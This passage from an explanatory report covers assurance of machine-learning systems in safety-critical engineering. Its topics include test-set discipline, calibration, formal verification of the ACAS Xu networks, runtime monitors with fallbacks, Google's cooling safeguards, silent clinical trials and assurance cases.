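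Before training, the developer records the design of the network, the training algorithm, the error measure the algorithm minimises, and the results expected on each dataset. An assessor can use these records to check whether the developer chose its targets before or after seeing the results. EASA also requires confirmation that the system cannot learn in service.

Training usually takes many attempts. If the network falls short near the sun, the learning curve helps explain why. A curve that is still falling suggests that more images would help, while a flat one suggests a problem that more images of the same kind would not fix, such as inconsistent labels or glare that saturates the sensor.

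The team can compare any number of versions on the validation set, but each time it tries one on the test set, the test becomes less trustworthy. Suppose a team has 20 versions that all miss 1.5% of aircraft, and tries each on the same 1,000 test encounters. A typical version misses 15. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the luckiest will miss only about 8, and the team could report a miss rate of 0.8% for a network that does not meet the 1% limit. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer has to collect a new one. For the camera system that means more staged flights, so the team has a strong reason to ignore the problem. An assessor should ask for the log of every run on the test data.

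EASA also asks how stable the training process is. To check this, the team can retrain the network several times from different random starting weights, or with a few labels changed. If the miss rates near the sun are 0.6%, 1.9% and 3.1%, the 0.6% may be due to luck, and the miss rate may well rise with the next update.

### What each kind of test shows

**Scenario tests** measure the miss rate and the false warnings in each scenario of the catalogue. They give the most direct evidence that the network meets its requirements, but they cover only the scenarios that somebody wrote down. Testers also need to count independent cases rather than images, because 50,000 images from 100 staged encounters amount to little more than 100 cases.

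**Robustness tests** measure how quickly performance declines as conditions get worse. EASA uses "robustness" for adverse conditions, including fog, inputs from outside the operating domain and deliberate attacks, and "stability" for ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. In the camera project, testers could add increasing amounts of blur to the test images and plot the miss rate. If vibration on the real aircraft blurs the image by up to 2 pixels and the miss rate rises sharply at 2.5, the margin is only half a pixel. The result applies to the aircraft only if the added blur resembles the real blur, so testers should first measure the blur in flight.

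**Checks for misleading cues** can go beyond changing the background. Testers can also digitally erase the aircraft and leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the network still reports an aircraft, it is relying on something else in the image. For example, if every staged encounter took place over the same airfield, the network may have learned to associate a particular ridge with an aircraft. These tests can expose a cue that somebody suspects, but a network that passes them may still rely on other cues.

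**Calibration** compares the network's confidence with how often it is right. If it reports 1,000 aircraft with 90% confidence each, about 900 should be real. The rest of the system uses these confidence values to decide when to warn the pilot, so an overconfident network can cause false warnings and an underconfident one can delay real ones. According to the National Academies committee, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data have to match the conditions of use closely.

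Average calibration, like average accuracy, can hide a problem. Suppose 500 of those reports came in clear air and were all correct, while the other 500 came in haze and only 400 were correct. The total is still 900, but in haze the network is right only 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Testers should therefore check calibration in each scenario, and check it again when the mix of conditions changes, for example when the system goes on sale in a hazier country.

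### Generalisation bounds are too loose for image networks

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than it did in training. EASA expects applicants to provide one, and gives this classic example:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit. The examples must come independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use.

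For a simple model with d = 100 and a million examples, the formula gives a gap of at most 3.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For an image network, d could easily be a million. With ten million examples, the bound is 55 points, so a network with no errors in training might still be wrong more than half the time. To reduce the bound to one point, the developer would need about 124 billion examples.

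EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. The MLEAP Consortium tried newer bounds on aviation tasks, and the results were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep networks.

A developer can instead derive a bound from the test set, however complex the model is. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard formula puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, at 95% confidence. This is the only useful kind of bound for the camera network, but it is just a conservative confidence interval and holds only under the test conditions.

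### Formal verification: the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a range, whereas a test checks only one input at a time. Its best-known success with neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford then set out to prove properties of those networks with a solver called Reluplex, which they published in 2017.

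Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, the difference between the two headings, and the two speeds. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties says that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". In full, it covers every input for which

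- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead,
- the headings differ by at least 3.10 radians (about 178 degrees), and
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

#### How a solver proves a property

The solver searches for a counterexample, here an input within those ranges for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

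Each network has 300 ReLU units, each either on or off for a given input. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether they have a solution. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so solvers need ways to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

For example, a network with two units takes an input x between −1 and 1. The units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the network outputs their sum. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

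1. **Bound.** Each unit outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This is too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that both units cannot be on together.
2. **Split.** The solver considers two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.
3. **Conclude.** Both cases stay below 1.5, so the property holds for every x in the range.

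In a larger network, a bound may settle a case after the solver has split only a few units, so the solver does not need to check each combination of the remaining ones. If the bounds stay loose, the solver has to keep splitting and may run out of time. Reluplex used a modified version of the standard method for linear equations and split units only when it had to. Most of today's leading tools instead combine bounding and splitting as described above.

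#### Results and running times

Katz and colleagues obtained all three possible outcomes:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks examined | 7.8 hours in total, about 11 minutes each |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41, about 2.7 hours each |
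| Large vertical separation, and the last advice was a weak left turn: advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network examined | 11 hours |

Solvers have become much faster since then. An annual competition compares them on standard problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems. The rules allow at most six hours for each set of problems, and the ACAS Xu set has had 186, so a tool gets less than two minutes per problem on average. For some years, the strongest tools have solved nearly all of the ACAS Xu problems within such limits.

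*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition ranked 13. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won both times. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false properties would be worse than none. A developer who relies on a proof for a safety case would do well to repeat it with a second, unrelated tool.

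#### What the proofs leave open

A proof covers only the stated property. The head-on property rules out one bad piece of advice in one situation. Proving it does not show that the turn the network recommends, or a sequence of such recommendations, avoids the collision. Some tools, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can also analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls over a period of time, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

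For a network that interprets images, the bigger obstacle is specifying the property to prove, since nobody can define "an aircraft is present" in pixels. Developers can still try to prove robustness to small pixel changes, but each proof applies only around one test image, so 1,000 proofs don't guarantee robustness around another image. The MLEAP Consortium found that most provable properties are local in this way, except where a network has few inputs.

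The competition's problems include VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer, a more recent design. The National Academies committee's statement that formal verification does not scale to large networks is therefore now a little too strong, although proofs about these image networks still cover only single images. In the camera project, formal verification would be most useful for a small network that turns the other aircraft's tracked position into advice, as in ACAS Xu. The main evidence for the network that finds the aircraft in the image has to come from tests.

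Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the limits, then ran it through a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

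Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because results in borderline cases can still change with the software or the computer. A developer can avoid most of the difficulty by proving a slightly stronger property than necessary. For example, the developer could prove that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by more than any rounding error on the onboard computer.

### Checking the installed model

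The tests and proofs so far cover the trained model on the development computer, so the developer has to show that they still apply after installation. EASA wants the developer to list every change made between training and installation, such as a new file format or rounded weights, and to set the permitted differences in advance. The developer then reruns the test set on the installed model, repeats the stability and robustness tests, and explains any difference in the results.

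Rounding can push a borderline score below the threshold, so the developer should compare decisions rather than average scores. This means counting the encounters in which the original system warned in time but the installed one gives no warning, or gives it after the aircraft are less than 1,800 metres apart. The installed system may also warn too late because it runs more slowly, even if every answer is the same. If the onboard computer processes only four images per second instead of ten, the system has 20 images instead of 50 in its 5 seconds of confirmation.

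For small networks, a proof could replace part of this testing. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for stating properties, can refer to more than one network, so a developer could try to prove that the rounded network's outputs never differ from the original's by more than a set amount.

Larger networks often need graphics processors, and EASA says that existing guidance on aircraft hardware does not cover some of their peculiarities, such as timing that varies from run to run. If the onboard computer is fast enough, the simplest solution is to run the complete verification on it, and EASA then no longer requires a separate analysis of how the two platforms differ. However, tests on recorded images cannot reveal a fault in the production camera. If its lens is slightly softer than the one used to collect the data, an aircraft that should cover 16 sharp pixels becomes a faint smudge.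 The developer can discover this only by flying some of the staged encounters again with the installed equipment.

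## Designing the system so that a wrong output does no harm

Tests and proofs cannot rule out unpredictable errors in a network that interprets images, so a safety-critical system that uses such a network has to tolerate those errors. Engineers usually surround the network with simple parts that they can verify by conventional methods. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) is designed for a learned component that may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the parts around it to stop that behavior from affecting safety. The developer then has to show that the surrounding parts work, and that they don't fail in the same situations as the network.

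### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions. If the system crosses a limit, a runtime monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out this arrangement for aircraft, mainly drones. It covers any function not built to aviation's assurance standards, including neural networks, car components, and industrial software whose source code is unavailable.

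Suppose a neural network flies an inspection drone that must stay above 30 metres and can descend at up to 5 metres per second. The standard's four parts would work like this:

1. **Input manager.** It checks sensor readings before the other safety parts use them. For example, it would reject an altitude of −4,000 metres, or one that jumps by 100 metres in a tenth of a second.
2. **Safety monitor.** It compares the altitude with a trigger threshold somewhat above the 30-metre limit. If detection and switching take half a second, the drone can lose 2.5 metres in that time. If the fallback can slow the descent by 2.5 metres per second every second, stopping it takes another 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres. With 2.5 metres more for altimeter error, the threshold is 40 metres.
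3. **Switch.** It connects exactly one controller to the motors at any time, and only the monitor can operate it.
4. **Recovery function.** This is the fallback. It stops the descent and climbs to 60 metres by fixed rules, using only data that the input manager has checked.

The monitor may then return control to the network. If it did so at exactly 40 metres, the drone could switch rapidly between the network and the fallback, which is called chattering in the standard. The designer could prevent this by keeping the fallback in control up to 50 metres, much as the half-degree band stopped the incubator alarm from flickering.

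ASTM counts the system as failed only if the drone goes below 30 metres. If the network never recovers and the fallback has to stay in control, the system is still operating safely.

This arrangement makes conventional assurance possible again. A rule such as "switch to the fallback below 40 metres" has one right answer for every altitude, so developers can trace it to code and test it thoroughly. The safety assessment sets the assurance level that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet, based on the hazard if the network fails. The developer can also update the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. But the standard warns designers not to use the arrangement to make up for a badly designed function. A network that triggered the fallback every few minutes would be useless, even though the system would remain safe.

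The part under supervision can even be a person. The standard's main example is a system for avoiding ground collisions. The pilot flies until impact is imminent, then an autopilot pulls the aircraft clear and the pilot gets control back. The US Air Force has fitted a version of this system to F-16 fighters.

The arrangement gives protection only in conditions where some monitor can detect the problem and some fallback can deal with it:

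protected conditions = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor works, and each F is the set in which one fallback works. When the drone flies under a bridge, the monitor can still detect a descent, but a fallback that makes the drone climb would send it into the bridge. The designer has to add a different fallback or keep the drone away from bridges.

### Output limits and different sensors

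A simpler safeguard is to restrict the output. In the earlier hospital example, a check for impossible doses caught only 20% of the network's errors, because most of the wrong doses were plausible. Limits work much better when every output within them is tolerable. For example, a network that can set an office's heating only between 18 and 24 °C may waste energy, but it can't make the office dangerously cold.

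Perception is harder to check, because no simple rule can detect that an aircraft is missing from a network's list of detections. The check needs another source of information. The camera system for light aircraft could add a receiver for the transponder signals that many aircraft send. Suppose the camera misses 1% of aircraft, the receiver misses 5%, and the two fail independently. If the system warns when either one detects an aircraft, it misses only 0.05%, but it gives the false warnings from both. If it warns only when both detect the aircraft, it gives fewer false warnings but misses about 6%.

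A low sun can dazzle a camera but has no effect on a radio receiver, so the two are less likely to fail together than two cameras would be. Both could still miss some aircraft, such as a white glider with no transponder flying in front of a white cloud.

### When the failure rates multiply

Suppose a network is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and its monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a wrong output gets through at a rate of

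1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that in a tenth of the network's errors the cause, such as fog, defeats the monitor as well. In the other nine-tenths, the monitor still misses 1 in 100. The rate becomes

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,000

This is 11 times worse, and a better monitor would barely help if it still failed in fog. Even if it caught every error in the other nine-tenths, 1 output in 10,000 would still be wrong and get through. The designer has to deal with the fog, for example by basing the monitor on radar.

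It is hard to show from data that the monitor fails independently of the network. By the 3/n rule, testers need to see the monitor catch about 300 network errors without a miss to support a claim that it misses at most 1 in 100. At 1 error per 1,000 outputs, the network produces 300 errors in about 300,000 outputs, which is as many as testers would need to test the combined rate of 1 in 100,000 directly.

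Testers can get 300 errors much sooner by feeding the monitor deliberately wrong outputs. However, if they do this only in clear weather, they will not learn that fog makes both parts fail. A small test on natural errors is more informative. If a tenth of the errors had a shared cause, as in the example, there would be about a 97% chance that the monitor would miss at least one of 30 natural errors. Such a test can therefore reveal a large dependence, although a small one could go undetected.

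The rest of the case for independence has to come from the design. Using different teams is not enough, as the experiment with 27 separately written programs showed. Independence is easier to argue for a monitor that applies one verified rule to one altimeter, because engineers can list most of the ways it could fail and check whether any of them would also mislead the network. A fault in a shared sensor could mislead both, which is why the incubator's sensor had to meet a stricter limit than its thermostat.

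### Abstaining when confidence is low

A developer can also use selective prediction, in which the system answers only if the network's confidence score exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a fallback. The developer uses labelled examples to find a threshold at which the answers given are accurate enough.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples a developer needs to show that at least 90% of the answers a system gives are right. If the true figure is 95%, the developer needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of showing that the system meets this target. A separate guarantee for each of 50 groups, such as types of patient, requires 450 answered examples per group, or 13,407 per group if the true figure is only 91%.

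A model can also answer fewer cases when the target is stricter. A skin lesion classifier could answer every case at a target of 80%, but only 52% of cases at 90%. Even a 90% target is far too low for most safety-critical decisions.

These guarantees hold only while conditions stay the same. To see what happens when they change, Priye and colleagues used networks that sort users' requests by purpose, again with a target of 90%. They first raised the share of requests that fitted none of the known purposes to 30%:

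| Response to the change | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | not given here |
| Correct for the new mix, knowing it exactly | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Correct for the new mix, using an estimate | 86.7% | 68.7% |

In practice a developer would have only the estimate, and the corrected system would miss its target.

They also tested a harder kind of shift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answers change, as when a new law changes the meaning of a road sign but not its appearance. Correcting for the mix of inputs does not help, because the mix has not changed. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, it could not certify any threshold and abstained on every request. Monitoring was also too slow to protect users in the meantime. With a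 shift of 2.5%, the detection rate was only 11.3% within 2,000 probes.

### A power-grid check and its blind spots

An experiment on power grids shows how a check can fail even with a safety margin. Grid operators need to know whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line. Simulating every possible outage takes time, so they use a quick approximate formula to pick out the ones that look safe and skip the full simulation for those.

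Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, tested several ways of doing this. The target was that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. On the largest grid model, with 1,354 connection points, the results under changed conditions were these:

| Method | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Share of full simulations run |
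|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the formula rates as safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Skip below a threshold set on past data | 67.1% | about 0% |
| Set the threshold from a random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The margin made no difference because the formula was badly wrong about many outages. Under stress, it predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that would cause one.

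The audit picks outages at random, including ones that look safe, and simulates them in full. It then sets the threshold from the results. If the formula gets worse, the audit finds more overloads and the system runs more simulations. A poor formula therefore increases computing time but does not make the check unsafe. In a separate test, Manoharan replaced the grid's usual controller with one that minimised cost and ignored line failures. The threshold set from past data let through 16.6% overloads and the audited check 4.3%, but the audited check ran 84% of the simulations.

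The audited check can skip far fewer simulations when the limit is stricter. With a limit of 1%, it had to simulate every outage on the two smaller grids and 76% on the largest. The check limits only the rate of dangerous outages among those it skips, so any particular skipped outage may still be dangerous. It does not cover voltage problems.

The audit works because a full simulation can supply the right answer within milliseconds. A car has no such reference for checking a random sample of its camera images while it is driving. People can label some of the images later, but by then the car has already acted on them.

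### Learned monitors, false alarms and missing safe states

A monitor that has to recognise fog or unfamiliar objects in camera images is usually a neural network itself. The developer then faces the same assurance problem with the monitor, including the limits of novelty detection described earlier. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests that large language models could help engineers write a monitor's rules, or predict what is about to happen so that the monitor can act sooner. But Ferrando wants the construction of monitors and the enforcement of their rules to stay formal. If a prediction proves unreliable, the monitor should discard it and return to its ordinary rules.

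Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend a Simplex arrangement for vehicles and robots that use foundation models. The model helps to interpret the scene and propose plans, but it does not control the vehicle directly. A formal rule such as "keep 2 metres from every cyclist" still depends on a list of cyclists. If the same network supplies that list to both the planner and the monitor, neither will account for a cyclist the network misses. Zheng and colleagues also want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, which helps only if the components can detect the failure.

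False alarms can make even an accurate monitor impractical. Suppose the monitor above catches 99% of the network's errors but also rejects 1% of its correct outputs. In a million outputs, it catches 990 of the 1,000 errors and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are real. People who receive such alarms will soon ignore them. If the system responds automatically, it switches to the fallback about 11,000 times, and each switch may carry its own risk. For this reason, ASTM wants designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate when they set the threshold.

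The most basic requirement is a safe state to fall back to. A drone can often hover, and a factory can often stop its machines. A car that stops suddenly in the fast lane may cause a crash, and an airliner cannot stop in the air. Its fallback has to keep it flying and eventually land it, possibly with the same failed sensors. The more the fallback has to do, the harder it is to keep it simple enough to verify. Some systems instead hand control to a person, but this works only if that person is ready to take it.

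### From advice to control: Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a well-documented industrial example, although the stakes are low because a mistake usually wastes energy or interrupts service. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. Staff decided whether to apply each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling.

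The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But they found that applying them took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make similar savings without them. In 2018, Google let it control the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

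1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and any that would break safety limits set by the operators. From the rest, it chooses the actions that should use the least energy.
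4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out.

The system also checks continuously for broken limits and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the data centre. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically transfers control to a neutral state without abrupt changes to the equipment. The fixed rules that previously ran the cooling remain as a backup. Operators can override any action or switch the AI off at any time.

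Google also limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings. It planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. Direct control began with a 12% improvement over past performance and reached about 30% after nine months, as the training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The savings from the two stages may not be directly comparable, but Google evidently found the direct controller worth using without it matching the adviser's 40%.

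Cooling suits this approach unusually well because temperature is easy to measure, decisions come minutes apart, and a proven fallback was already in place. The years of recommendations also let operators see what the system would do before it could act. However, the evidence comes from the company itself, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards had to intervene. The example therefore shows that the design can work, but it does not establish a failure rate that a safety-critical application could rely on.

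### Official guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for more dangerous industrial systems, such as those that run dams, water treatment and traffic signals. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with eight partner agencies, representing seven countries in all. It advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, because AI usually makes the whole system more complex.

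Much of the advice to operators matches the designs above. They should set thresholds at which a system without AI takes back control, add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, and estimate how many false alarms to expect for each real fault. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also need to keep practising manual operation, because the manual fallback may fail if they are out of practice.

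CISA is more cautious than Google about direct control. Google's operators supervise the system but do not approve each action. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, CISA calls for using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person when necessary.

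The guidance's strongest warning is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can mislead operators by inventing plausible but false information. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but a better average score would not by itself answer these objections.

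According to CISA, language models typically run in a company's business systems and use data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run closer to the equipment. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. A language model could then draft a maintenance plan from a pump's vibration records, and an engineer would review the plan before anyone touched the pump.

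## Trial, approval, release and later changes

Even after a developer has verified a model and built safeguards around it, most of the evidence comes from recordings, simulations and staged tests. This evidence does not show what happens when live data arrive late or in the wrong format, or how busy people respond to the output. Developers can find out by releasing the system in stages, so that unexpected problems early on affect few people or none.

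### Four stages from finished model to wide use

In a silent trial, the system runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. In a supervised trial, people receive the outputs while somebody else stands ready to correct mistakes. A limited release puts the system in the hands of a few ordinary users, and expansion adds more users and places. For the camera system that warns light-aircraft pilots of collisions, the stages might look like this:

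| Stage | Question | Evidence for moving on | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial: ten aircraft record warnings that their pilots never see | Does the system behave on live images as it did in tests? | At most one false warning per 10 flight hours; no lost images or late outputs | Results clearly worse than in the laboratory, until somebody finds the cause |
| Supervised trial: pilots get the warnings, with a safety pilot aboard | Do pilots respond correctly? | In staged encounters, pilots find the other aircraft and turn away in time | Pilots ignore warnings, or stop looking out of the window |
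| Limited release: 50 private aircraft in one region | Does the system work without the project team? | Recordings and pilots' reports stay within the limits through all four seasons | A dangerous failure that nobody can explain; a rise in false warnings |
| Expansion: new regions and types of aircraft | Do the earlier results hold there? | A short silent trial in each new region gives similar results | Conditions outside the range that the developer assessed |

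A silent trial measures the rate of false warnings much faster than the rate of missed aircraft. If the ten aircraft fly 1,000 hours in total, a system exactly at its limit gives about 100 false warnings, which is plenty to estimate the rate. But in this example an aircraft comes onto a collision course only once in 1,000 hours, so the trial will probably include about one real encounter. Even the 50 aircraft in the limited release would have only about ten encounters in a year if each flew 200 hours. The evidence about missed aircraft therefore still has to come from staged encounters, and a year in service without a miss adds little to it.

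The developer should set the stopping rules before the trial, so that the results cannot influence them. If the limit is one false warning per 10 hours, a system exactly at the limit would give about 10 false warnings in 100 hours. It would give 20 or more by chance in only about one in 300 such periods, so a rule that stops the trial at 20 would seldom stop a system that meets the limit. Some events should stop the trial the first time they happen, such as a warning that makes a pilot turn towards the other aircraft.

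Medicine has a longer version of the same sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for a system that helps doctors choose heart drugs. The first two stages use past records, first from the developer's own hospital and then from other places and times. The next four are a silent trial, a small study of how clinicians use the advice, a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, and surveillance after release.

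### Silent trials in hospitals

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. It clears up in many infants, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery, and identifying them can take years of scans and some painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network from Toronto that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. The developers trained it on 1,643 kidney examinations of 294 patients, holding back a random fifth for testing.

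From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual, without seeing the network's predictions, which a separate team recorded. The network had easily passed its laboratory test, but it failed completely on 523 new examinations. The table gives its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

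| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same patients, with age and side of the body added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| The same again, with images saved in the original file format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

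The network had flagged every kidney as obstructed, mainly because of the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the two still differed as inputs to the network after the same cropping and brightness adjustment. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, most of the performance returned. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more of their obstructions on the right side, but giving the network that information barely helped.

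The 0.85 is weak evidence by itself because the team had used the same patients to find the fix, so the second silent trial, on 711 new examinations, was important. Its results were good, though the network still cleared fewer unobstructed kidneys than it had in the laboratory. Kwong and colleagues checked subgroups and found that the network caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in each. It caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but a network that missed 39% of such kidneys would still catch six in a row 5% of the time.

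Large language models can do worse in live use too. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. On 263 past notes, its F1 score, which falls when a system misses real cases or raises false ones, was 0.92. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The live scores also cover the cause that the doctor gave and how certain it was, but this is unlikely to explain the decline, because the system had scored at least 0.92 on each of these details in the past notes.

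They then gave the system to 17 research staff, who reviewed some notes with its help and some without. The median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. Staff were also more likely to get every detail of a note right, but their grading of severity did not clearly improve. A silent trial could not have shown these effects. It also cannot show whether people come to rely on the system too much, and a study of 20 notes is too short to show that either.

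Smaller declines may be common. *DEPLOYR* reports that most of its 12 models for predicting laboratory test results scored several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records. One likely reason was that some data in the hospital's archive had not yet reached the live system when the models made their predictions. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial, not the test on past records.

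Hospitals have no agreed way to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025, few of which reported checking the outputs against patients' actual conditions. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney trial, calls for mandatory silent trials. The kidney trial supports her position, since it harmed no patients and found a fault that would have made the network useless.

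Silent trials work less well for systems that control movement. If a silent driving system would have braked but the human driver did not, every later camera image shows the consequences of the human's choice. The developer has to use simulation and supervised driving to find the situations that the system's own driving would have created.

### Building a small assurance case

By this point the developer has test results, proofs, trial records and a hazard analysis. The developer combines these in an assurance case, which starts from a claim about safety, uses an argument to break it into smaller claims, and supports each smaller claim with evidence.

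For the camera system, the top claim might be that the pilot gets a warning in time in at least 99% of encounters within the operating domain. A timely warning depends on the network seeing the other aircraft and on the computer being fast enough. The figure also means little if pilots use the system outside its domain. That gives three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| In every scenario, the network misses at most 1% of aircraft | 300 staged encounters in each scenario without a miss | All the encounters used the same two aircraft |
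| The warning comes at least 15 seconds before a collision | Timing tests on the onboard computer | The tests had one aircraft in view, and a busy sky may slow the computer down |
| Pilots do not rely on the system in haze | A limit in the flight manual | In the supervised trial, some pilots flew on into haze and stopped looking out |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, like the pilots who flew on into haze. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The two staged aircraft are an example, because the network may well detect gliders too, but nobody has shown that it does.

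The developer has to resolve each doubt or change the claim. For example, the team might stage 300 more encounters with gliders and helicopters. If the network detects them all, the doubt is resolved. If it misses 20 gliders, the claim is false, and the team can retrain the network or exclude gliders from the claim. Excluding gliders leaves a hazard that the pilot has to handle, so the team must then show in the case that the pilot can handle it.

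In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) explain that a fault tree identifies events that could cause harm, whereas a defeater identifies a weakness in the argument. In their example, a developer claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The claim could then be wrong even if the wind reading on the ground is accurate.

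### UL 4600 and the problem of confirmation bias

The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It dates from 2020. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) announced the current edition, which added examples for lorries. The standard lists the topics a safety case must address but does not prescribe any technology or design. The developer must supply claims, argument and evidence for each topic that applies.

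Conforming to UL 4600 may not be enough to show a buyer that a product is safe. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the text of the standard, describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which a principal contributor last updated in 2021, the developer needs an independent assessor, but that assessor may work for the same company. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team judge its technical content. The company need not publish the safety case or the assessment.

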